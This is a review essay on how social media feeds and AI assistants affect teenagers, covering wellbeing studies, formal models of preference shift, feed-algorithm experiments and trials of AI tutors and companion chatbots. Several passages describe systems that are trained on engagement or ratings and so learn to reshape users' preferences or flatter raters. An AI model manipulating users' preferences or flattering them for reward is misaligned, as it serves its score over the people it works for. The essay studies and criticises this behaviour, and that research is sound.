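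There is some evidence of severe harm. In the British birth cohort, people who had used social networks at all by 11 had higher odds of having attempted suicide by 17 (adjusted odds ratio 1.34). The adjusted links with distress, self-harm and diagnosed depression or anxiety were not significant. Tsomokos tested several outcomes, so the suicide result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The diary study gives less support to the idea that social media badly affects a minority. It found small negative effects in most adolescents, and it did not measure mental illness.

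Those who doubt a general harm can point out that the link shrinks in better-designed studies. In Manchester, the correlation between use and symptoms was weaker when researchers compared each pupil with themselves over time, and extra use in one year did not predict symptoms in the next. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, also studied changes within people and called the effects "small at best". If an extra hour a day did the typical teenager serious and lasting harm, the Manchester researchers, who studied 25,000 pupils, should have found some sign of it.

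That is good evidence that spending extra hours on social media for one year does not have a large, lasting effect on the typical 13-year-old. It is much weaker evidence about children under 12, pupils who have used social media heavily for years, or the effects of particular feeds. The case for caution is strongest for children of about 11 to 13 who spend several hours a day online, especially if they sleep less as a result, and for older teenagers who cannot stop when they want to. Cohort studies cannot settle whether limits would help these groups. Researchers have to test that by changing young people's access, as they have begun to do in pilots with UK families and in the evaluation of Australia's minimum age.

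### What the studies do not measure

These researchers measured symptoms, life satisfaction, self-esteem, closeness to friends and sleep. None tested whether social media changes what young people come to value. The nearest measure is in the British birth cohort, whose members rated at 14 how much they trusted other people. The indirect link through distrust was tiny and significant only in girls. The analysis included no earlier rating of trust, so it cannot show that anyone's trust had fallen.

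Wellbeing is a poor substitute for a measure of how preferences change. Suppose a 14-year-old who wants to play guitar gives up on the idea after a year of watching polished performances. If she no longer minds, her life satisfaction may stay the same, or even rise because she has stopped feeling bad about not practising. A study of her wellbeing would find no harm, although the feed might have changed what she wanted from her life.

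Researchers could ask young people every year how much they care about learning a skill, being admired, having money or helping others, and compare the answers with what their feeds had shown them. The random-intercept model would not suit this study well because it assumes that everyone has a stable level they tend to return to, and a young person whose values are still forming may not have one yet.

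## When the system changes the preferences it serves

A feed or an assistant may change what its user wants, which is called a preference shift. Designers usually treat a user's preferences as fixed, so they try to find out what the user wants and build a system that provides it. But if the system causes a shift, "satisfy the user's preferences" is no longer a single goal, because the user may want different things before and after it.

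Better data would not solve this. Suppose the designers of a video service knew exactly how much the 14-year-old with the guitar would enjoy every clip, today and in a year's time, after any feed the service might show her. They would still have to decide which of her possible future tastes to serve, and how much her present taste should count.

### A model of preferences that can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores the step, and developers train the system to earn the highest total score. This single reward function represents what the user wants, and it never changes.

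Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put a changeable user into this picture. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of states of mind that the user could reach. Each state of mind, θ, covers anything that affects the user's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
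- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and state of mind θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user would give a step when in state of mind θ.

The system's actions can change the user as well as the world, and the user may score the same action differently in different states of mind. If one plan is best under every reward function the user could come to have, designers can choose it. If no such plan exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

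In their main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob would now score the first such recommendation at −100, but once he was a believer he would score each later one at +100. He now wants the system never to show him this material, but as a believer he would want it always to do so.

Most people would side with the present Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome. A boy who hates reading might score his first novel at −100 and later ones at +100, and few people would blame the teacher who gave him the first. Because the mathematics is the same, the judgement that only one influence is legitimate has to come from outside the model.

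### Clips or guitar

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose a feed can lead the 14-year-old to spend her evenings on video clips or on her guitar over two periods of a few months each. What she does in the first period changes how she values both activities in the second.

| State of mind | Value of an evening of clips | Value of an evening of guitar |
|---|---|---|
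| At the start | 2 | 3 |
| After a period of clips | 7 | 0 |
| After a period of guitar | 1 | 5 |

Counting one typical evening per period, the designer can score two periods of clips against two periods of guitar in at least four ways:

| Objective | What it adds up | Clips | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | Every step, as she would score it at the start | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Each self at the time | Each step, as she scores it when it happens | 2 + 7 = 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
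| Final self | Every step, as she would score it at the end | 7 + 7 = 14 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| No objection | Nothing; it rejects a plan if any self along the way would prefer the other | Initial self objects | Nobody objects |

Judging by the initial self favours the guitar. Carroll and colleagues show that this objective is not entirely safe, even though a system would seem to gain nothing by changing a user's mind if only her original opinion counts. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. The objective can also cause lock-in, where a system goes on enforcing a wish that the user has outgrown. If the 14-year-old had started out preferring clips, the same rule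 would have kept her watching them, however much she later wanted to play the guitar.

If each period is scored by the preferences the viewer has at the time, clips win by one point. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender does something close to this when developers train it to maximise total engagement over time, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. In the example, such a system would show clips. The first period scores 2 instead of 3, but the clips produce a viewer who gives the second period a 7. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training will favour feeds that create keen viewers if those feeds earn higher totals.

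The final self prefers whichever activity she has ended up with, and clips score higher because she is more enthusiastic as a viewer than as a player. Carroll and colleagues think this objective gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because the total leaves out every earlier objection. They compare it to the usual way of training assistants on human ratings, where raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters raters or hides its faults may score well because of its effect on them.

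Only the guitar passes the no-objection rule. She prefers it by 6 to 4 at the start and by 10 to 2 after a period of playing. On the other path, she becomes a viewer who is delighted with the result, but she would have objected to it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version of this rule, called unambiguous desirability. A plan passes only if every self the user could become, including selves the plan never produces, would score it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. The designer then picks a passing plan that could not be better for one self without being worse for another.

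In the guitar example, the answer then depends on what "doing nothing" means. If she would play the guitar without the feed, the plan to show her clips fails because her initial self objects. If she would watch clips on some other service, the guitar plan fails because the keen viewer she might have become scores the guitar at 0 and the clips at 14. Either way, the only plan that passes is the one that leaves her where she would have been without the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious and may often recommend inaction. They suggest that when nothing else passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

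### When she has no preference to begin with

Now change one row of the example, so that she starts by valuing both activities at 2.5:

| Objective | Clips | Guitar |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 5 | 5 |
| Each self at the time | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Final self | 14 | 10 |
| No objection | Nobody objects | Nobody objects |

Her initial self is indifferent. After a period of clips, she is glad to have had clips, and after a period of guitar, she is glad to have had the guitar. The no-objection rule therefore permits both plans. Two objectives still favour clips, but only because a keen viewer gives higher scores than a keen player, and it is doubtful that a viewer's 7 and a player's 5 measure the same thing. These objectives also reward the company for making her easy to please. This is the danger when a company applies Pettigrew's method to someone whose tastes it helps to form.

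Preferences that are still forming are harder to deal with than settled ones that change. If a system changes a settled preference, a designer can at least weigh the objection the user's earlier self would have, but a preference that is still forming may have no earlier wish behind it for the system to violate. The 14-year-old could spend a year on clips, approve of every step, and never learn that she would have approved just as much of a very different year.

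Looking only one period ahead, which Carroll and colleagues call the myopic objective, does not help much either. In the original example, a myopic system chooses the guitar, because she values it at 3 and clips at 2, and then chooses it again once she has become a player. When the starting values are equal, it has to break the tie, perhaps by showing whatever is popular. If that is clips, she will come to prefer them by 7 to 0, and the system would appear from the company's records to predict her taste very well.

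Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If a company estimated her starting values at 2.4 for clips and 2.6 for the guitar, a small error could reverse their order, and so reverse the result under both the initial-self and no-objection rules. For activities she has never tried, she may have no starting value to estimate.

A designer could try to settle this by asking how her tastes would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues consider this but note that people's natural development isn't always good for them. Natural development is also hard to define for a 14-year-old who has other apps on her phone and friends who use the same ones. The remaining option is to treat one point of view as correct, which requires a judgement about what is good for her. That judgement could be modest. For example, a designer might ask which path leaves her better able to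 stop, or to take up something else, without deciding whether she ought to be a musician.

### How far ahead the system plans

Engineers can also change how many steps ahead a system tries to maximise its score. If the 14-year-old's original values continued over n periods, and each self scored her own period, the totals would be:

clips = 2 + 7 × (n − 1)

guitar = 3 + 5 × (n − 1)

The guitar wins by a point over one period, but clips win by a point over two and by 17 over ten. A system that plans further ahead has more time to make up the points it loses by changing her. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of cases, in which a user can move permanently from one state of mind to another. If the average score is eventually higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

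A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, because clickbait gets a click now and reduces people's trust in the service only later. Planning further ahead would take that lost trust into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A longer horizon penalises influence that eventually annoys people, but not influence that leaves them contented.

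### Two selves in the same evening

In Carroll and colleagues' model, one self replaces another over time. But the girl who plans at breakfast to practise and watches comedy at five o'clock has conflicting wishes within a single day. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of conflict and compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest may finish the bowl without wanting to, and a host who refills it out of kindness has misunderstood what the guest wants.

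In the model, a user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a thoughtful side, system 2. After each item there is a probability p that system 1 carries the user straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to go on. It stays interested after each item with probability q, and while it is interested an item is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits at all, this gives:

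items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each equation covers the items she is glad to watch, and the second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her away altogether. With invented values of v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness, p | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
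|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that sees only the number of items watched would think its feed was improving until the day she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. But sessions can also be long because the feed is good for her. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.95, she watches 20 items and gains 20. The session length is almost the same as in the fourth row of the table, where she gains 1, so even a company that cared only about her welfare could mistake one case for the other.

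The model explains unstable preferences well, but it relies on a long-run self whose preferences are settled. Kleinberg and colleagues treat those preferences as the user's actual ones. That is reasonable for an adult who knows that an hour of videos will spoil her evening. A 14-year-old may not have a settled long-run view, and her impulse to rest after school may sometimes be wiser than her plan. They also assume that the long-run self, which they call system 2, can predict fairly accurately how good a visit will be. A user who misjudges this may keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off, and the company would see no fall in use.

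This model assumes that watching does not change anyone's preferences, and the equations give a strange result if it does. Suppose that months of clips halve the pleasure she gets from the guitar, so that W falls from 1 to 0.5. With p at 0.9, her calculated benefit from the feed rises from 1 to 10.5. It rises because she has less to go back to and so gives up less with each extra clip, not because the feed has improved. A company that carefully measured users' welfare, and not just their viewing time, could still count this as a success.

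### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think the search for the right self to satisfy is incomplete. They object that Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule always allows a system to do nothing, and in practice would often allow little else. In their view, influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should decide which kinds of change to allow. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's wellbeing within five limits:

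- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
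- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Two of these limits do little to protect the 14-year-old. She would endorse either year afterwards, so reflective endorsement allows both. Inner coherence may even favour the clips, because her plan to practise conflicts with her wish to watch, and a feed that gradually made her give up the plan would reduce that conflict.

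Bounded influence does better. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and limit both the total distance between them and the distance at any one time:

distance at time t = d(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

They leave the distance measure open. Suppose a designer treats the user's two values as a point on a graph, measures distance in a straight line, and assumes that her tastes would otherwise have stayed at 2.5 and 2.5. A period of clips moves her tastes by 5.1, and a period of guitar moves them by 2.9. A limit of 3 at any one time would allow the guitar but not the clips, breaking the tie that the no-objection rule left.

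But it breaks the tie by preferring the smaller change, and growing up consists of large changes. The result also depends on the baseline. If she would otherwise have watched clips on another service, the clips move her by 0 and the guitar by 7.8, so the same limit would rule out the guitar. Kanwal and Tran say they have not settled the baseline, the distance measure or the size of the limits. They suggest the right baseline may differ by setting, and educational software might have to be compared with a human tutor.

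Empowerment under uncertainty fits still-forming preferences best, because it gives a designer guidance even when the user has few settled preferences to satisfy. A feed that followed it would be slow to conclude from two weeks of viewing that she likes clips and not guitar lessons. But Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it. Like Feinberg's open future, it also faces the difficulty that pursuing one option can close off others, since learning any instrument well takes time away from other things.

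### Assistants that hold on to old preferences

An assistant could avoid pushing a user anywhere new by staying close to what it has learned about her. Tomašev and colleagues used simulations to study what happens if it does. They gave each of 1,000 simulated users a personal assistant and represented values as positions in a space with 60 dimensions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the main equations are:

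change in the user's values = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in the assistant's model = λ × (V − M)

V stands for the user's current values and M for the assistant's picture of them, which lags behind because it averages over the past. E stands for the values that would suit the user's surroundings, which keep moving. The user learns from her surroundings at rate w, the assistant updates its picture at rate λ, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her back towards that picture. If the surroundings move at a steady speed, she ends up trailing them by this distance:

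lag = speed × (α + λ)/(λ × w)

With the researchers' default settings (speed 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a user lags by 0.04 when the assistant exerts no pull (α = 0). Raising α to 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and raising it to 0.5 increases the lag to 0.24. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the lag falls to about 0.05.

The lag grows in proportion to the speed of change. If the right values for a person's circumstances change five times as fast at 14 as at 40, an equally loyal assistant would hold the teenager back five times as far. In the simulations, people also kept using assistants that held them back, because use depended only on how well the assistant matched the user, and both fell behind together. The researchers add that people would be even less likely to stop using a flattering assistant, because they would find it harder to notice that its picture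 of them was out of date.

As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence and learn faster when the user is far from the values that suit her surroundings. This works in the simulation, where the program has access to those values, but nobody knows them for a real 14-year-old. The researchers also acknowledge that their model assumes social change is heading in the right direction, and that loyalty to older values could protect people from a harmful shift. For example, a girl whose classmates have all started starving themselves might benefit from an assistant that remembers how she used to eat.

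A more basic weakness is that the simulations assume the pull α rather than measuring it in real users, so they cannot show whether assistants hold people to their old values at all. They show that if assistants do, the harm is greatest for people whose circumstances are changing quickly. In the guitar example, anchoring would preserve the user's early preference for playing if she had one, and would otherwise hold her to whatever she happened to do first.

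### Experiments on real recommenders

Direct evidence of preference shift is scarce. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that experiments with real users depend on what platforms allow and usually end too soon, while simulations depend on researchers' assumptions. One simulation, *SimUSER* (2025), had 50 language-model "users" browse a film service that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate those genres more highly. That may reflect how people respond to repetition, or only what the language model learned from text about people.

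The best evidence from real users concerns politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people in the United States took part in 2023, according to Science Media Centre España's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

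Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after returning to the chronological feed. The effect of this real feed therefore lasted after people stopped using it, much as the effect of a period of clips does in the guitar example. The effect came partly through users' own choices, since nobody made them follow those accounts.

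The experiment also suggests that some preferences move more easily than others. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes that neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. This fits Kanwal and Tran's idea that preferences come in layers, though seven weeks is too short to show that the deeper layers won't shift.

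Andrea Costa of Bocconi University points out that Facebook users' political attitudes did not measurably change either when researchers working with Meta switched off the algorithm around the 2020 US election. One possible explanation, given the X result, is that the algorithm had already had its effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar argument about short experiments in general. A recommender may have spent years shaping whom people follow, and a few weeks of a different feed will not undo that. Even a chronological feed contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. A null result from switching off an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm never changed users' attitudes.

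*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week in spring 2022, the platform slightly boosted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The researchers compared 100,000 randomly assigned users with 100,000 others. The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

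Luo and colleagues explain this as discovery. Some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely shown them any, so it had no evidence of the taste. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender began to show more celebrity content. This is plausible for adults with established tastes. But viewing records would look much the same if the reminders and the videos that followed had created the taste, which may be the better explanation for a young user who had never cared about celebrities. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people what they cared about before the first video appeared.

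Some researchers now measure attitudes as well as clicks. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a field experiment that tested five alternative ranking methods on consenting users' real feeds. The experiment tracked users' behaviour and surveyed them repeatedly. The planned outcomes included empathy between political groups, mental health and political knowledge. A similar study could ask teenagers how much they care about being admired or learning a skill, and test whether a different ranking changes their answers.

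None of these results is specific to people under 18. The X experiment could understate a feed's effect on them, because a 14-year-old may not yet have a party loyalty that keeps her opinions stable, or overstate it, because she may scroll past politics altogether. Researchers who run such an experiment with teenagers will need to keep surveying participants for months after the feed returns to normal. They will also have to decide in advance what to do if the experiment changes what some participants want, because turning the algorithm off on X did not reverse its effects.

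## Whether assistants build or replace developing abilities

An assistant can affect a 14-year-old's abilities without changing her tastes. If she asks it to write the opening paragraph of her history homework, she gets the paragraph but misses some practice in writing one. If she asks it how to make up with a friend, she may get better at talking to people, or she may start talking to the assistant instead. Controlled trials on schoolwork suggest that assistants that give answers leave pupils worse at working alone, while some systems built as tutors raise test scores. Researchers know much less about the effects on relationships, where most of the evidence comes from surveys.

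### A mathematics trial in Turkey

The best-known trial of assistants in schools took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used GPT Base, a plain chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included input from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. The third group had only ordinary materials such as their textbook. Everyone then took a test on the topic without AI.

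KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results for both AI groups, compared with students who practised without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

A 17% lower score would be, for example, 50 marks if the other students averaged 60. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and did worse when they lost access to it.

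Students' success during practice was a poor guide to how much they learned. GPT Tutor more than doubled the number of practice problems students solved, yet they learned no more than students with a textbook. A developer who trained an assistant on how well each session went, or on how pleased students were afterward, would have had no reason to prefer a system that teaches students over one that does the work for them.

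The trial shows that a more careful design can prevent the loss, but not that hints alone prevented it, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. GPT-4 made many mistakes in school mathematics that newer assistants rarely make. Greater accuracy could improve or worsen the results, since students learn more easily from correct explanations but are also more tempted to copy correct answers.

### Tutoring systems in British schools

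More recent trials have tested systems designed for teaching, with better results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model with extra training in how to teach. In the trial, 165 pupils from five UK secondary schools received tutoring by chat on Eedi's mathematics platform. Pupils supported by LearnLM later solved 66.2% of new problems on the topics that followed, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. This is a harder test of learning than repeating what a pupil has just practised.

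The sample was small, and the companies were testing their own products. Human tutors also stayed involved, and they praised the model for drafting questions that made pupils think. The result therefore supports an assistant working alongside a teacher more than one that a pupil uses alone.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a larger trial with pupils preparing for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. The trial randomly assigned them either to an AI tutoring platform called Medly or to their usual revision. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, and the usual-revision group averaged 11.39. The difference of 2.56 marks (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73) is about a third of a standard deviation, a substantial gain for a school programme.

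But 285 of the 929 pupils who took the first test missed the last one (33.2% of the usual-revision group and 27.7% of the Medly group). The trial exaggerates Medly's benefit if the usual-revision group lost more of its strongest pupils, and understates it if that group lost more of its weakest. It is also unclear what Medly was compared with, because most teenagers now use chatbots for schoolwork and "usual revision" may have included a good deal of ChatGPT.

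Only the Turkish trial compares hints with answers directly, because neither British trial had a group using a plain chatbot. The three trials give developers good reason to offer hints, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT's Study Mode, but they do not show that every assistant that withholds answers will help users learn.

### Working alone afterwards

Pupils in these trials used tools that researchers had chosen. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studies what students did on their own initiative, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out. The researchers compared mathematics problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with ones that are harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. A change in teaching or in students' general motivation would probably affect all of this work, whereas copying from a chatbot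 should mostly affect unsupervised work on the problems that are easy to hand over. The researchers conclude that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

One of the researchers, Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. That is plausible, but the evidence is strongest for mathematics, where researchers can quickly test whether someone has learned a method. No comparable trial shows what happens to a 14-year-old who has an assistant write her opening paragraphs for a year.

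Using an assistant may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI help. The helped group did better until the researchers took the AI away. On the last three problems, the helped group solved 71% and the others solved 77%. The helped group also skipped more problems, but that difference was not statistically significant. The drop in correct answers is small (d = −0.20), but it followed a single session. If the effect built up over a school year, it would affect pupils' self-control as well as their knowledge of fractions.

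Another experiment found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants had to work out the root cause of a problem, with or without AI, and then answer questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The contrast may arise because the questions were about the task participants had just finished. A person can answer such questions by remembering what an assistant explained, without being able to solve a new problem.

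Neither of these experiments focused on school pupils. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2026) notes that most evidence on AI and mental effort comes from adults and college students. Those results may understate the risk to younger users. An adult who lets an assistant do her fractions has already learned the skill and can probably recover it with some practice. A child who does the same may never learn it, and will then find it harder to notice when the assistant is wrong.

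Assistants can also change how pupils work with each other. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some classrooms, children turned to AI instead of classmates with their questions, and quieter pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. Some children fell silent when others used an AI answer to dismiss what they had said. A mathematics test would not measure these changes, even though school is partly meant to teach pupils how to argue with each other.

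### Friend-like and machine-like chatbots

Young adolescents tend to prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. In both, a pupil complains that classmates ignored their ideas in a group project, and the chatbot encourages the pupil to talk to them about it. The friend-like chatbot says that it cares and will always be there to listen. The machine-like one is also kind, but points out that AI has no feelings and describes what usually helps students. Participants read the conversations in random order and did not chat with either system.

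Leaving out those who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, the preferences were:

| Preferred style | Adolescents, for themselves | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Machine-like | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were twice as likely as their children to choose the machine-like style, but most parents still chose the friend-like one. Letting parents decide would therefore not reliably lead to a more distant chatbot.

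The adolescents felt emotionally closer to the friend-like chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues also conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. That is a generous reading, since the helpfulness ratings (4.29 against 3.88) differed by more than the trust ratings, although the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The machine-like chatbot's wording may also have affected the ratings. It refers to itself in the third person and cites research, which could put off a 12-year-old who would have accepted a plainer reminder that she was talking to software.

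Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the machine-like one, and their parents reported weaker family relationships. The differences were around half a standard deviation, but only about 35 adolescents chose the machine-like chatbot. The group that chose the friend-like one was close to the national average on family relationships and anxiety, so preferring a warm chatbot does not by itself indicate a problem.

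Similarly, Neugnot-Cerioli reports that in a British survey by Internet Matters, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with AI felt like talking to a friend. The share was 50% among children with special educational needs or health conditions requiring professional help. These results suggest that training an assistant on young users' approval will make it friendlier, and that the change will appeal most to those with the least support elsewhere, but they don't show that friendly chatbots harm these children.

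### Asking a chatbot for help with feelings

The share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to almost one in five between RAND's two surveys. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the later survey, which 1,009 people answered in November 2025.

The increase is probably real, but its speed is uncertain. McBain and colleagues date the earlier survey to 2024, while the original report, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, gives February and March 2025, which would put the surveys less than nine months apart. The question wording changed slightly, and the earlier survey drew on an additional panel. Both surveys counted anyone who had ever asked AI for mental health advice, but only about one in twelve of all respondents in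 the later survey asked at least monthly.

The headline figure also includes young adults, who were more likely than teenagers to use chatbots this way. The share was 24.1% among 18- to 21-year-olds and about one in ten, before weighting, among 12- to 14-year-olds.

Of those who had asked for advice, 91.7% found it at least somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues warn that some may have been responding to flattery. Almost two-thirds had told nobody that they had asked. For a teenager who is afraid of her parents' reaction, that privacy may be the main attraction, but it also means nobody can correct bad advice. People who had recently talked to a clinician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too, so chatbots were not simply replacing clinicians.

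### The case for help

The strongest argument for these uses is that many young people have no good alternative. McBain and colleagues cite research in which four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode had received no mental health services. The psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues think AI may be most useful to teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counselling, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), which describes their article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. A teenager can also use an assistant to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a person.

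Trials of chatbots built for mental health have found benefits. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and found that chatbots reduced distress by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If distress followed a normal distribution, the average chatbot user would have ended up less distressed than about 64% of people in the comparison groups.

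That result applies only partly to a 14-year-old using ChatGPT. The review covered people aged roughly 15 to 39, and the most consistent results came from systems that select prepared replies. The overall result for systems that write their own replies, as ChatGPT does, was inconclusive. The search for trials ended in January 2025, so it missed newer assistants.

A chatbot might also replace something worse than a conversation with a friend. In *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, an opinion article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) suggest that some teenagers may use AI instead of scrolling through distressing posts. Whether a teenager loses anything by spending an evening with a chatbot depends on what she would have done otherwise.

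### The case for harm

Critics worry most about chatbots that agree too easily. Ha and her colleagues warn that teenagers may replace difficult conversations with easier ones and come to expect friends and partners to be as available and approving as a chatbot. One of the high school students, Susana Ortega, told ASU News that AI is "programmed to like you" and that people who are always satisfied do not learn from obstacles.

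Neugnot-Cerioli explains how that learning may work. Suppose the 14-year-old teases a friend about a bad haircut, expecting her to laugh, and the friend stops speaking to her. The reaction surprises her, so she has a reason to think again about her friend, apologise and be more careful next time. A chatbot that laughs at every joke gives her no such reason. If she asks the chatbot whether she was wrong and it tells her the friend is oversensitive, she may also lose her reason to apologise.

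Some experiments support part of this account. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. The research did not focus on teenagers, and it measured what people thought soon after the conversation, not how their friendships turned out.

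Paediatric journals mostly offer expert judgement on this question because there is little evidence. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, another opinion article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, argues that teenagers who avoid awkward moments with people will lose practice in building trust and resilience. A review in *Pediatrics*, summarised by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in March 2026, says that AI companionship might ease adolescents' loneliness but that dependence on it can reduce their time with other people. The review raises greater concern about younger children, who may not be able to tell AI from a person and could misunderstand what a friend is. The January article in *JAMA Pediatrics* says there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how generative AI affects health.

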